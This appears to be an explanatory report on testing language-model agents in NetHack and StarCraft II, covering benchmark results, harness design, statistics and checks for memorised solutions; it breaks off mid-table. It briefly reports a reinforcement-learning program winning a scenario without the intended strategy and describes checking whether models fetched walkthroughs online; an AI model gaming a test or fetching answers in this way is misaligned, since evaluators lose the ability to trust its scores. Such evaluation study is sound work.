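6. **Publish the results of every game.** For NetHack, list the seed, deepest level, experience level, points, steps, turns and cause of the ending. Give the average with a confidence interval, the median, and the share of games that reached important milestones. Report each game in a suite separately as well as the overall average. A best-of-*k* score needs *k* and the ordinary average beside it. If no game ended in a win, give the highest win rate that the results still allow, which is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or just under 5% after 64 games.

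## NetHack results from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, the best language model averaged under 2% progression in NetHack. In September 2026, another model won the game. The results published in between can't be treated as a single trend, because they come from different harnesses and some are averages while others are a single best game.

### Bots before language models

Programs had won NetHack before any language model played it. Ryan and colleagues count two wins by bots before 2020, both in an earlier version of the game. One of the bots, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 as a Tourist, one of the weakest starting characters. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula, and SWAGGINZZZ used a cluster of rented machines to predict the game's next numbers. According to the makers' page, *SWAGGINZZZ*, a person played for about six minutes to find a fountain, and the bot finished the game in about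 another minute. The game took 2,087 turns. A patch soon fixed this weakness.

Predicting dice rolls takes little of the planning and caution that NetHack demands of people. The NetHack Challenge, a contest at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested those abilities better. Some entrants were symbolic bots, which followed hand-written rules, and others were neural agents, which used networks that had learned from experience or examples. No entrant won the game, but *NetHack is Hard to Hack* reports that the symbolic bots' median score was more than four times that of the neural agents.

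Programmers could give symbolic bots explicit rules based on what players had worked out over decades, such as when to pray. A neural agent that learned by trial and error had to discover the value of prayer from games that mostly ended in early deaths. Language models offered a possible way around this problem because they had been trained on players' guides, so nobody had to turn the guides into rules.

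### From 1.57% to 20.61%

Paglieri and colleagues published the first BALROG results in November 2024. With their standard agent, o1-preview averaged 1.57% progress over five games of NetHack. The next three text-only models scored between 0.35% and 0.37%. Even o1-preview was still playing near the top of the dungeon.

BRAID, an agent that used Claude Opus 4.5, later scored 6.96%, more than four times o1-preview's average. Both the model and the harness had changed, so the two scores cannot show how much each contributed to the increase.

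In January 2026 the hobbyist blogger Kenny published *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, about building Glyphbox, a harness for the game. Fox and colleagues describe Glyphbox as made specifically for NetHack. It gave the model ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring, and let it keep notes. To save space, Glyphbox hid some observations and kept only a moving window of recent history in the prompt.

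The best of 37 Glyphbox games with GPT-5.2 scored 12.56%, but this does not mean that Glyphbox usually played better than BRAID. If only 3% of its games scored that high, a set of 37 would still include at least one about two-thirds of the time.

In the best game released through BALROG, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.61%. Reaching dungeon level 15 is worth 30%, so Astra's hero never got that far.

The table puts these figures beside two results from earlier sections.

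| Model and harness | Games | Progression | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, BALROG's standard agent | 5 | 1.57% | average |
| Claude Opus 4.5, BRAID | – | 6.96% | reported score |
| GPT-5.2, Glyphbox | 37 | 12.56% | best game |
| GPT-6 Astra, BALROG | – | 20.61% | best released game |
| GPT-5, CodeHack's skills | 32 | 4.64% | average |
| GPT-5.6, PRO-LONG | 10 sets of 5 | 40.8% | best game, after earlier games on the same seed |

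Cupiał and colleagues report that GPT-5, with help from a large library of skills, reached dungeon level 6 in 54% of its games and level 8 in 25%. Anyone extrapolating from average results like these in the summer of 2026 would probably have expected a win to be years away.

### The first win by a language model

On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won NetHack 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public online server. Its character was a dwarvish Valkyrie named CodexDelver, and the game lasted 37,140 turns. Kenny, who set up the attempt, calls it the first recorded win by a language-model agent "as far as I can determine".

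Anyone can confirm that CodexDelver won from Hardfought's public record of the game. The record can't prove that a language model was playing, so the evidence for that is Kenny's account and the material he published from all three attempts.

The Hardfought server names each game's record file after the time the game began, and the number in this file's name corresponds to 9 September. The winning game therefore seems to have taken about 12 days, including any pauses, at roughly 3,000 turns a day.

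In January, Kenny had believed that a model would need a carefully handmade harness to win. In September he left the work to Astra. He wrote none of the code and did not read what Astra had written. His description of the result covers four parts:

- **Observations.** Astra played through a text terminal, as a person would, with some added structure.
- **Actions.** It sent commands in batches, in a way meant to avoid the equivalent of blindly holding down a key.
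- **Helper programs.** Ordinary code did the tedious parts of the game.
- **Memory.** Astra kept its notes in files instead of relying on one enormous conversation.

Researchers had already tried each of these ideas, for example in CodeHack and PRO-LONG, but it was new for the model to assemble the harness without a programmer's help.

Astra could also consult NetHack's source code during the game. The code contains the exact rules for everything from prayer to the final ritual, so Astra did not have to rely on knowledge from training.

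Astra won NetHack on its third attempt. Kenny, who has played the game on and off for years and has never won, said Astra came "pretty darn close to winning" on the first. The second attempt also fell short.

### How a win fits with low scores

Astra's best released BALROG game scored 20.61%, but the same model won NetHack on Hardfought, which counts as 100%. The conditions differed in several ways, shown here alongside those of BALROG's standard agent.

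| Condition | BALROG's standard agent | Astra on Hardfought |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | last 16 observations | files that the agent kept |
| Tools | none | its own harness and helper programs |
| Reference material | only what the model learned in training | open book, including the source code |
| Commands per decision | one | batches |
| Result reported | average over several games | a win on the third attempt |

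The number of attempts does not fully explain the gap between Astra's best game and the BALROG average. Even if Astra's first two games on Hardfought had scored zero, its average over the three would be 33%, well above the best released BALROG game. The true average must be higher, because a hero who nearly wins has gone very deep into the dungeon.

The game version is not a likely explanation either, because the current release of the NetHack Learning Environment, the software that BALROG builds on, also uses NetHack 3.6.7.

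Memory and tools probably matter a great deal. Astra could record the locations of staircases and stored items, which the standard BALROG agent soon forgets. The harness also made a large difference to Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

Reference material could prevent failures caused by misremembered rules. A model that misremembers how long to wait between prayers may die from a single prayer made too soon, but an agent with the source code can look up the rule first. This helps most late in the game, where the rules are obscure and few players have experience.

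Astra also benefited from playing a Valkyrie, a strong fighter. Ryan and colleagues describe the wins to date by bots and AI agents as narrow, with "lucky seeds" and beginner-friendly roles. Their company was promoting a rival system, so they had a reason to play down those wins. But they are right that a win with a Valkyrie is weak evidence of how Astra would do with a Tourist.

Because death in NetHack is permanent, modest advantages like these can make a very large difference in results. If a win takes 20,000 decisions, an agent that makes one fatal error per 18,000 decisions on average wins about a third of its games. If a poorer harness raises the error rate to one in 2,000, the agent wins about one game in 22,000.

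Batching also reduces the number of decisions, so an agent that sends ten commands at a time has a tenth as many chances to choose badly, as long as the batch stops when danger appears.

The Hardfought game differed from the benchmark runs in memory, tools and reference material, so it is unclear which of them made the win possible. The low benchmark scores measured how well the model played with a short memory and nothing to consult, and the win shows that it could do better under other conditions.

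### Whether practice helps

Astra's first attempt nearly succeeded, so practice in earlier games can explain only part of its win. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether agents get better at NetHack by playing it.

Six models played NetHack through Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Each model played ten new games, reviewed them, and could then edit its saved instructions, skills, Python tools and notes before the next ten. The models' weights stayed fixed, so anything an agent learned had to be in those files. The cycle ran from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 40, for a total of 410 games per model. All six models played the same games at each checkpoint, so none had easier dungeons.

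The table compares average NetHack points over the first three checkpoints (30 games) with those over the last five (50 games). All figures are approximate.

| Model | Checkpoints 0–2 | Checkpoints 36–40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 6,000 | three times as high |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 | +27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 | +18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 | +4% |
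| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 | −26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 | −43% |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 improved reliably. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve to its scores and found that it had made 90% of its gain by checkpoint 11, after 110 of about 400 practice games.

Even its later average is only about half the 11,342 points scored in Jeurissen and colleagues' tests by autoascend, the bot that won the 2021 challenge. The comparison is rough, because those tests used only Valkyries and points are a poor guide to progress. But it suggests that in 2026 a strong model with hundreds of games of practice could still trail a bot that used handwritten rules from five years earlier.

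Skill at learning one game did not carry over to another. Singh and colleagues define *plasticity* as the gain in an agent's score on new games divided by what the learning cost:

plasticity = (score after learning − score before learning) / cost of learning

The cost covers playing the practice games and revising the files. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity of any model across chess, Go and Hex, but its NetHack scores fell. In chess, agents with low plasticity often had a relevant note or tool in their files but did not use it, which may be one reason some agents fail to improve.

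GPT-5.6 agents improved over five games on one seed in PRO-LONG, but both versions of GPT-5.6 got worse in Singh and colleagues' experiment, where every round used new dungeons. This difference is consistent with some of PRO-LONG's gains having come from remembering a particular dungeon, but it can't confirm that because the two studies used different harnesses and scores.

### Antithesis's search

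In November 2026 the software-testing company Antithesis announced a far higher success rate. Ryan and colleagues, who work at Antithesis and include its chief executive, report that the company's system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, with a median time of under two minutes on those seeds. They also describe it as the first system that can beat the game quickly and repeatedly with any kind of character.

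Antithesis sells a descendant of the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs to find faults. NetHack was part of the project from the start, when one founder proposed building a fuzzer smart enough to beat it. Ryan began working on the problem in 2020. A user now gives the system a partial description of a task, and the system works out the rest through search and optimisation. AI agents can operate it, but it works differently from a language model that reads each observation and picks the next move.

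Antithesis's search to "find a path to victory" can return to any earlier moment of a game and try something else, which an ordinary player cannot do. Antithesis runs programs on a *deterministic hypervisor*, a simulated computer on which the same inputs always produce the same results, so the search can go back either by restoring a saved copy or by replaying the inputs that led to that moment.

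If a game has ten dangerous stretches and a player survives each one 10% of the time, a player who must get through all ten in one life wins one game in ten billion. A search that can return to the start of each stretch needs about ten tries per stretch, or 100 in all. It can find a winning path in minutes even if it chooses moves no better than the player does.

Going back to an earlier state also removes much of the game's uncertainty. If the hero dies after drinking an unknown potion, the search can return to the moment before and avoid that potion. The final path may look brilliant because it relies on information no player could have had at the time. SWAGGINZZZ gained a similar advantage in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers.

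The 80% is the share of seeds on which the search found a winning sequence of moves. It isn't comparable to Astra's one win in three attempts, because Astra had to survive each game without knowing what came next. Antithesis's result does give evaluators a lower bound on the share of dungeons that can be won. A search can find a winning path in nearly four in five dungeons within five minutes, so unlucky dungeons are a poor explanation for why an agent almost never gets past level 8.

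In their post of 13 November, Ryan and colleagues still name Astra's win as the most recent by an AI agent.

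## Running and reading a StarCraft II test

StarCraft II runs in real time, so an opponent keeps mining, building and attacking while a language model generates its reply. Every test must handle this delay, and the method it uses determines which parts of the game the model plays.

### When the game does not wait

Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, measured how long model calls take in TextStarCraft II, an early test environment for language models. Over 20 winning matches, a call took 12.1 seconds on average, and a match of about 20 minutes needed 636 calls. The calls for one match added up to 7,695 seconds, or more than two hours. The game therefore has to pause during calls, or the model will act far less often than its designers intended.

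Delay does the most harm in battle. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test battle between two armies of 22 units that lasted 12.14 seconds. A model that takes 12.1 seconds to answer would have given its first order as the battle ended.

Researchers use five main remedies, often in combination.

| Remedy | How it works | What it removes from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | the game stops until the model answers | time pressure |
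| Queued orders | one answer supplies many orders, which the harness releases over time | reacting to events between answers |
| Scripted unit control | ordinary code places buildings and steers units | micro |
| A small or fast model | a quick model picks each action, sometimes under a slower model's plan | the stronger model's judgement in single decisions |
| A program written beforehand | the model writes code, which then plays alone | the model's ability to adapt during a match |

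Ahn and colleagues' own system, HIMA, relies on long queues of orders. Three small models, each trained on professional matches with a different kind of army, propose orders for the next three minutes, and GPT-4o-mini merges the proposals into one plan. HIMA plans only 11 times per match, which takes 247 seconds of model time. It makes a new plan early if more than ten enemy units come into view, which limits the damage from a stale plan. Win rates were highest with plans of three to four minutes. With longer plans, HIMA responded too late to threats, and shorter ones required more model calls without raising the win rate.

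A report should give both the game clock and the real clock to show whether the game paused. One of Ma, Zhao and colleagues' full matches lasted 12 minutes 48 seconds on the game clock and 13 minutes 26 seconds on the real clock, so it ran almost without interruption. In their separate battle tests, the game advanced eight updates, then paused until every unit had an order.

### From AlphaStar to TextStarCraft II

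DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, was a neural network trained only to play StarCraft II, so it avoided the delay of running a language model. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and beat leading players. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to massive amounts of human data and a training league in which versions of the program played one another, and notes that this took a lot of computing power. Researchers turned to language models partly to avoid that training, since a general model already contains some knowledge of the game.

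Ma, Mi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, built TextStarCraft II to test this idea, and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The agent plays Protoss against Zerg. One cycle works as follows:

1. The python-sc2 library reads the state of the game, and an adapter writes it out under six headings: resources, units, buildings, work in progress, visible enemies and research.
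2. Hand-written rules shorten each observation.
3. After *K* observations, the harness combines the shortened versions into one summary.
4. The model reads the summary and works through a fixed list of topics, including its own economy, the enemy's likely strategy and possible improvements. It ends with a list of commands, such as "BUILD PYLON".
5. The harness picks the commands out of the reply, matches inexact ones to the nearest valid command, and puts them in a queue.
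6. The game takes one command from the queue at each step. Scripts find a place for the building or steer the army.

Ma, Mi and colleagues call steps 2 to 5 the *chain of summarization*. In symbols,

σ = S_MF(S_SF(*o*₁), …, S_SF(*o*_K)) and (*a*₁, …, *a*_K) = Ex(CoT(σ)),

where S_SF shortens one observation *o*, S_MF combines *K* of them into the summary σ, CoT is the model's step-by-step reasoning, and Ex extracts *K* actions *a*. One call therefore covers *K* steps of the game, but by the time the last order leaves the queue, the situation behind it is at least *K* steps old.

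TextStarCraft II's commands give the model very little control over a fight. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) reuses these commands and lists all 72. Most train units, construct buildings or start research, and four send out scouts. Only two direct the army, one to attack and one to retreat, and neither specifies a target.

The model can still make strategic choices from this menu. Five minutes into one recorded match, the agent saw a Roach Warren, the building that lets the Zerg produce tough ground units called Roaches. It predicted an early Roach attack and ordered two kinds of defensive building before any attack came.

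### What the first tests found

Ma, Mi and colleagues tested ten models against the built-in AI at level 5. They trained four small open models on records of GPT-3.5's matches and used the others as they were. Nine models played 20 matches each:

| Model | Wins out of 20 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on matches | 9 |
| Qwen 1.8B, trained on matches | 8 |
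| Gemini Pro | 5 |
| GLM-4 | 4 |
| Claude 2.1 | 3 |
| ChatGLM3 6B, trained on matches | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on matches | 1 |

The tenth model, Llama 2 70B, could not produce usable commands. Two models won more than half their matches. Ma, Mi and colleagues say that most of the models defeated level 5, which is true only if a single win counts as defeating it.

Winning at this level also requires little variety. The small trained models did little besides build large numbers of Stalkers, a basic ranged unit, yet one with 1.8 billion parameters won more often than Gemini Pro or Claude 2.1. GPT-3.5's results also depended heavily on the prompt. It won none of its level 5 matches with a simple prompt and half of them with one that led it through the analysis in stages.

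A separate test asked four chatbots about the game's basic rules, the three races, typical strategies, standard build orders (the sequence in which a player builds things) and counters to well-known strategies. Grandmaster-level players and GPT-4 graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. GPT-4 came first, followed by ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard. The models handled the basics reasonably well but had trouble with which buildings unlock which units and with supply, the limit on army size, which a player raises by constructing more buildings. Both weaknesses matter in play. For example, an agent that forgets a prerequisite gives orders the game cannot carry out.

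The trained Qwen 1.8B played people in real time on home computers. It lost all ten matches against a professional and all ten against a Grandmaster, won five of ten against a Gold league player, and won all ten against a beginner. Ma, Mi and colleagues conclude that it plays at Gold level. Their conclusion rests on matches against one Gold player, and five wins in ten is compatible with a true win rate between about 19% and 81%.

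### Taking the scripts away

These results do not show how much the scripts contributed. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *LLM-PySC2*. Their environment offers the full set of PySC2 actions, including more than 100 text commands for the Protoss, and splits the work among several agents. A Commander and a Developer make the large decisions, while others steer groups of units and choose where to put buildings. The agents query the model at the same time, so adding more of them does not lengthen the wait.

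Either kind of detailed work can also go back to scripts. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 12 full matches at each level under three conditions:

| Who handles the details | Level 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts steer units and place buildings | 100% | 100% | 92% | 50% | 42% | 8% | 0% |
| The model steers units | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The model places buildings | 75% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

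The model won 11 of 12 matches at level 3 with scripts to steer its units and place its buildings, but won none without either script. When it had to steer its own units, its economy developed just as well, but it made frequent mistakes in combat. When it had to place buildings, it often chose dangerous or invalid positions. In the version NeurIPS published in 2025, Li and colleagues conclude that language models can win complex scenarios but cannot reliably generate correct decisions, especially with the full set of actions.

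A small model may still be capable of low-level control. Shen and colleagues also built an agent, StarEvolve, for SC2Arena, which supports all three races and orders to individual units. StarEvolve's Planner writes an instruction such as "Build a Barracks", and its Executor turns it into a precise order. Verifiers check the instruction and the order against expert rules and current resources, and send faulty ones back for correction.

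These checks made a very large difference. Shen and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 7B play 60 matches at level 7 in each configuration, 20 with each race against the same race:

| Configuration | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Planner and Verifiers | 55% |
| Verifiers only | 40% |
| Planner only | 37% |
| Neither | 2% |

The last figure is one win in 60. Training the model on its best decisions from winning matches raised its win rate from 55% to 73% and the share of its orders that the game could carry out from 48% to 85%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from giving valid orders more often rather than choosing a better strategy.

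Comparing these results with TextStarCraft II takes some care, because researchers use two sets of names for the same difficulty levels.

| Level | Name in TextStarCraft II | Name in SC2Arena and in Zhang and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Harder | Hard |
| 6 | Very Hard | Harder |
| 7 | Elite | VeryHard |

Shen and colleagues compare StarEvolve's win rates at "Harder" and "VeryHard" with 50% and 8.33% for TextStarCraft II. Those figures match Ma, Mi and colleagues' results at levels 5 and 6, but StarEvolve played one level higher, at 6 and 7. The comparison therefore probably understates StarEvolve's advantage.

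### EpicStar and a ten-point lead

Wu and Hu's agent, EpicStar, adds a memory of past victories to TextStarCraft II. They had a rule-based bot play 20 matches at levels 6 and 7, and stored 4,592 moments from five of its wins. During a new match, EpicStar finds stored moments from the same game time, picks the three with the most similar units and resources, and takes the action from the closest one. The language model also generates actions at intervals, which EpicStar uses when it finds no action in memory.

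With GPT-4o, EpicStar won 65% of its matches at level 5. The lowest figure for the chain of summarization in the same comparison is 55%, with GPT-3.5. EpicStar's 65% comes from 40 matches, but Wu and Hu took the 55% from Ma, Mi and colleagues, who played 20. The standard error of the difference between two win rates is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂) = √(0.65 × 0.35/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/20) ≈ 0.134.

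EpicStar's 10-point lead is about three-quarters of a standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of roughly 16 points for the older method to one of 36 points for EpicStar. Even with 40 matches per agent, the standard error would have been 10.9 points, which is larger than the lead. A test would need about 380 matches per agent to detect a true difference between win rates of 55% and 65% four times out of five.

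The two figures also come from different models. Comparing the same model with each method gives these results:

| Model at level 5 | EpicStar | Chain of summarization | Lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.5% of 40 | 55% of 20 | 2.5 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75% of 20 | 60% of 20 | 15 points | 14.6 points |

Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance. More matches alone would not have made the results fully comparable, because Wu and Hu also used different maps and a newer version of the game, and removed some fixed routines from the attack and defend commands. The saving in tokens is much clearer. EpicStar used about 75,000 per match, compared with 518,000 for the chain of summarization.

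Wu and Hu also tested EpicStar with GPT-4o-mini but without the model's suggestions, so the agent relied entirely on the stored moments. It still won 60% of games at level 5, compared with 67.5% for the full agent. According to the published algorithm, EpicStar calls the language model only to make suggestions, so copying a scripted bot's old moves seems to account for most of the wins. The suggestions may have mattered more at level 6, where the win rate was 30% with them and 17.5% without, but that gap is also only 1.3 standard errors.

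### Tests of 2026 models

All the language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Two papers from September 2026 tested much stronger models, and both found ways around the delay.

In JEV-Star, GPT-6 Astra writes a plan and a fast commercial model called JEV carries it out. Astra updates the plan roughly once a minute, taking a median of 27.6 seconds. JEV chooses the next command from a menu in 0.42 seconds, during which the game updates about nine times, and ordinary code moves the units. Playing Protoss against Zerg on one map, the pair won all four of their matches at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7, the strongest opponent that does not cheat. They lost their only match at level 8. A win cost $3.71 on average, nearly all of it for Astra's plans.

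On its own, JEV played 20 minutes against level 2 without winning or building a second base. A base costs 400 minerals, and the menu listed only what JEV could afford at that moment. JEV kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals when it made a decision, so the menu never offered a second base. When Astra's plan included one, the harness blocked less important purchases until JEV had enough minerals. In one level 7 match, Astra set this goal after a minute and a half, and JEV ordered the base at 2 minutes 57 seconds, moments after reaching 400 minerals.

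Ma, Zhao and colleagues point out that they also improved the menus and the handling of orders when they added Astra, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. Four matches are also too few to establish a win rate. The agent won all four, but an agent that wins only half its matches would do the same one time in 16.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had a coding agent write a program that plays StarCraft II without calling a model during the match. They gave the agent a description of the game, the raw programming interface and an empty file. The agent wrote the program in Python, tested it against the built-in AI and decided for itself when to stop revising. The finished program then played 16 matches on maps and seeds the agent had not seen.

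| Opponent | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra, three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite (level 7) | 0% | 59% on average | 12, 16 and 16 wins out of 16 |
| Cheater: Insane (level 10) | – | 0% | 16, 5 and 12 wins out of 16 |

These are by far the strongest results against the built-in AI in this group of studies, and the programs had to handle combat as well as the economy. Astra won 33 of 48 matches across its three sessions at level 10, but those matches tested only three programs.

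The test measures a different ability from playing a match. In one session, an agent noticed that a program had nearly run out of time before winning. It replayed the match with extra logging and found that the army had no record of any enemy buildings and was wandering instead of attacking. It wrote a search routine that covered the whole map, and the next attempt took 67% less time. The agent debugged the program well, but it did so between matches, with no opponent to take advantage of the delay.

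### What a win over the built-in AI shows

The built-in AI is a modest opponent by human standards. Wu and Hu estimate that level 5 corresponds to the middle of the Silver league, level 7 to the bottom of Gold and level 10 to the bottom of Platinum. Three leagues lie above Platinum, so a program that beats every level may still lose to a good human player. AlphaStar reached the highest of the three.

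The built-in AI's fixed rules also let an agent or its designers prepare for it. Huang and Xiao's coding agents developed their programs against the same opponent they later faced in the test. Astra's best level 10 program won 59 of 60 matches across all ten levels, but the programs it developed against level 7 won at most one match in six at level 10. The built-in AI has several styles of play, and an average win rate can hide a weakness against one of them. At level 6, EpicStar won one match in eight against opponents that attacked very early, compared with three in eight against those that built up their strength first.

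An agent can win more often without getting better at predicting where the enemy will be. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict what the player will see five seconds after giving an order, so that the agent can reconsider before it acts. In matches between two Terran players on one flat map, this raised win rates by 30, 15 and 30 percentage points at levels 5, 6 and 7. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, the model's predictions were much more accurate for the agent's own units but slightly less accurate for the enemy's. The agent may have won more because it managed its own side better.

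Most of these studies use one pairing of races, usually Protoss against Zerg. Ahn and colleagues tested HIMA in all nine, with 50 matches each. These are its win rates at level 7:

| HIMA plays | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 48% | 68% | 82% |
| Terran | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Zerg | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Protoss against Zerg, the pairing most earlier work used, gives 82%, while the average across all nine pairings is 26%. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the Terran results are low because Terran armies need more careful control in battle and the scripts control Terran units worst. If so, much of the apparent strategic ability behind the 82% depends on scripts that suit the Protoss.

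JEV-Star's battle tests show how much fighting ability such scripts can replace. JEV won 7 of 105 battles when it had to steer each unit itself, under a plan from Astra. Units with long-range weapons often do best by stepping back from a close-range attacker while they reload. Units kept attacking in 794 of the 930 decisions where they were reloading, an attacker was close and they had room to move away.

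In *HLSMAC*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to test strategy more directly by building 12 short scenarios from the Thirty-Six Stratagems, a classical Chinese collection of ruses. In one, 14 enemy units attack the player's base, and the player's seven soldiers are too far away to save it. If the soldiers threaten the enemy's base instead, the attackers turn back and arrive in small groups that the soldiers can defeat one at a time.

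Four language models made 432 attempts at these scenarios and succeeded three times. The prompt included the expected solution in 144 of the attempts, and only one of those succeeded, so knowing the plan was not enough. In one scenario, GPT-5 had to lower a barrier to let the enemy in and then raise it to trap them. A human expert lowered and raised it once, but GPT-5 kept raising and lowering it, and the enemy escaped. Hong and colleagues used Li and colleagues' interface, which may lose information when it turns a plan into orders, so they could not tell how many failures came from misunderstanding the stratagem and how many from poor execution.

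Wins in these scenarios can also be misleading. A reinforcement-learning program won 93% of its attempts at one scenario, but replays showed that it had not used the intended stratagem. Hong and colleagues therefore also recorded how often units approached the important target, how much damage they did to it, and how often they used special abilities.

A win over the built-in AI is good evidence that the agent and its scripts can keep an economy growing, build units and structures in a workable order, and attack with a large enough army. It is much weaker evidence that the agent can work out what an opponent intends and change its plan in response. To test that, the agent must play opponents that also adapt, such as people or the other agents in SC2Arena, and the test must record what the agent had seen each time it changed its plan.

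## Checking whether the model recalls or reasons

When a StarCraft II agent sees a Roach Warren and orders defensive buildings, it may have worked out what the enemy is planning, or it may be repeating advice from one of the many guides in its training data. Its orders would look the same either way. Evaluators call it *contamination* when a model's training data includes a test's content or guides to it.

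### Four kinds of contamination

A model may have met four kinds of material about a game before it plays.

| Material | NetHack | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | available in the public source code and wiki | available on public pages that list what units cost and do |
| Strategy guides | available | available, including published build orders |
| The exact levels or maps | mostly not, because each game builds a new dungeon | available, because a published map is the same in every match |
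| Records of the benchmark | available, such as BALROG's code and published games | available, such as earlier agents' code and prompts |

Generated dungeons block only the third kind, memorised levels. A new seed moves the staircases, but the rules stay the same. NetHack's guides carry over to new dungeons especially well because their authors wrote them for players who would each face a different one. The protection against memorised levels is also incomplete, because a few levels have fixed designs. These include Sokoban's block-pushing puzzles, and players have published the solutions.

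A model that has seen the benchmark before still has an advantage in new dungeons. A transcript of an old BALROG game shows the wording of the harness's observations and the commands it accepts, though not where the next staircase is. A company could also train a model on thousands of NetHack games with other seeds, which would give it practice for the test without showing it the test's dungeons.

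Luo and colleagues make a related point about Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments with generated levels. Testing a program on new levels shows whether it has merely memorised its training levels, but a good score doesn't show that it could play a different game.

### Does knowing the rules spoil the test?

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a key debate over how much language models reason and how much they retrieve memorised patterns. A sceptic would argue that NetHack's hardest problems test knowledge, so a high score mostly reflects recall of the game's wiki. A newcomer would need many deaths to discover how to survive Medusa or perform the final ritual, while a model trained on the wiki can recall the answers from the start.

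The opposing view is that NetHack tests how well a model applies knowledge over thousands of steps. Human players also read guides, and many read the source code, so a model trained on this material is in much the same position as they are. The early results support this view. The wiki and source code were public long before 2024, yet the best model that year averaged under 2% progression, and models tested in BALROG ate rotten food that they could describe as dangerous.

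Those results show that having the knowledge isn't enough to play well, but they don't show that a model could play well without it, which the sceptics doubt.

The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. An agent's knowledge of the documentation is not a problem when the test is whether it can do a long job in a well-documented field, but ordinary NetHack reveals much less about whether it can work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. *ADAM* (2024), which introduced an agent for Minecraft, separates recall from reasoning by sorting models into four types based on their prior knowledge of the game's recipes and their ability to make inferences.

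### Looking for memorised solutions

The easiest check is to ask the model what it knows before it plays. *ADAM* turned Minecraft's crafting recipes into questions and found that GPT models knew far more of them than the open models it tested. The TextStarCraft II paper also questioned chatbots about StarCraft II. To check for memorised levels, a tester can name a level and ask for its solution.

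A correct and specific answer is strong evidence that the model has seen the solution, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the board might trigger recall even if the question did not.

A tester can therefore also search what the model writes during play. The company Quesma did this for Baba Is You, the commercial puzzle game that BALROG's Baba Is AI imitates. Its levels are fixed and walkthroughs are online, so a model could have memorised the solutions. *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (Migdał and Grabowski, July 2026) reports that they used Claude Fable 5 to search all 522 winning runs for remembered levels and solutions.

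The prompts never named the game, but models recognised it from the board. Only one of the winning runs contained a recalled walkthrough. It was for the wrong level and did not fit the board, and the model then won by ordinary search. In one failed run, Gemini 3.5 Flash mistook a level called Jelly Throne for "Prison" and applied Prison's solution. Recalling the rules was more useful. The same model remembered that a player wins immediately when one object is both "YOU" and "WIN".

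Migdał and Grabowski also checked whether the models looked up the answers online. The software gave the models network access, so they could have downloaded a walkthrough, but none tried. MiniMax M3 considered searching online but wrongly assumed that it couldn't.

Newer models played in August, and Migdał again found no signs that they knew solutions ahead of time (*Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*). He contrasted this with SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but did not explain how he checked the new runs.

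The July search is good evidence against wholesale copying of solutions. It can't rule out subtler help from memory, because a model may use what it remembers without writing it down. One of the models under test also did the search, so the result would have been more convincing if people had read a sample of the transcripts.

### Changing the names but not the game

Another approach is to disguise a familiar game and see whether the model plays worse. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) uses the example of a rook to explain the purpose of the disguise. A model may predict that a piece called "rook" moves in straight lines because it has read about chess, without using the rules it was given. Replacing the name with a meaningless one removes that clue.

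Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

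Claiming 2, 7 and 6 is the same as filling the top row. Because this magic square is itself famous, Rada and Lisý also added five to every number, so players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30.

Each model played 100 games of each version against an opponent that never makes a mistake. The table gives the share of moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good.

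| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers adding up to 30 | Change in points |
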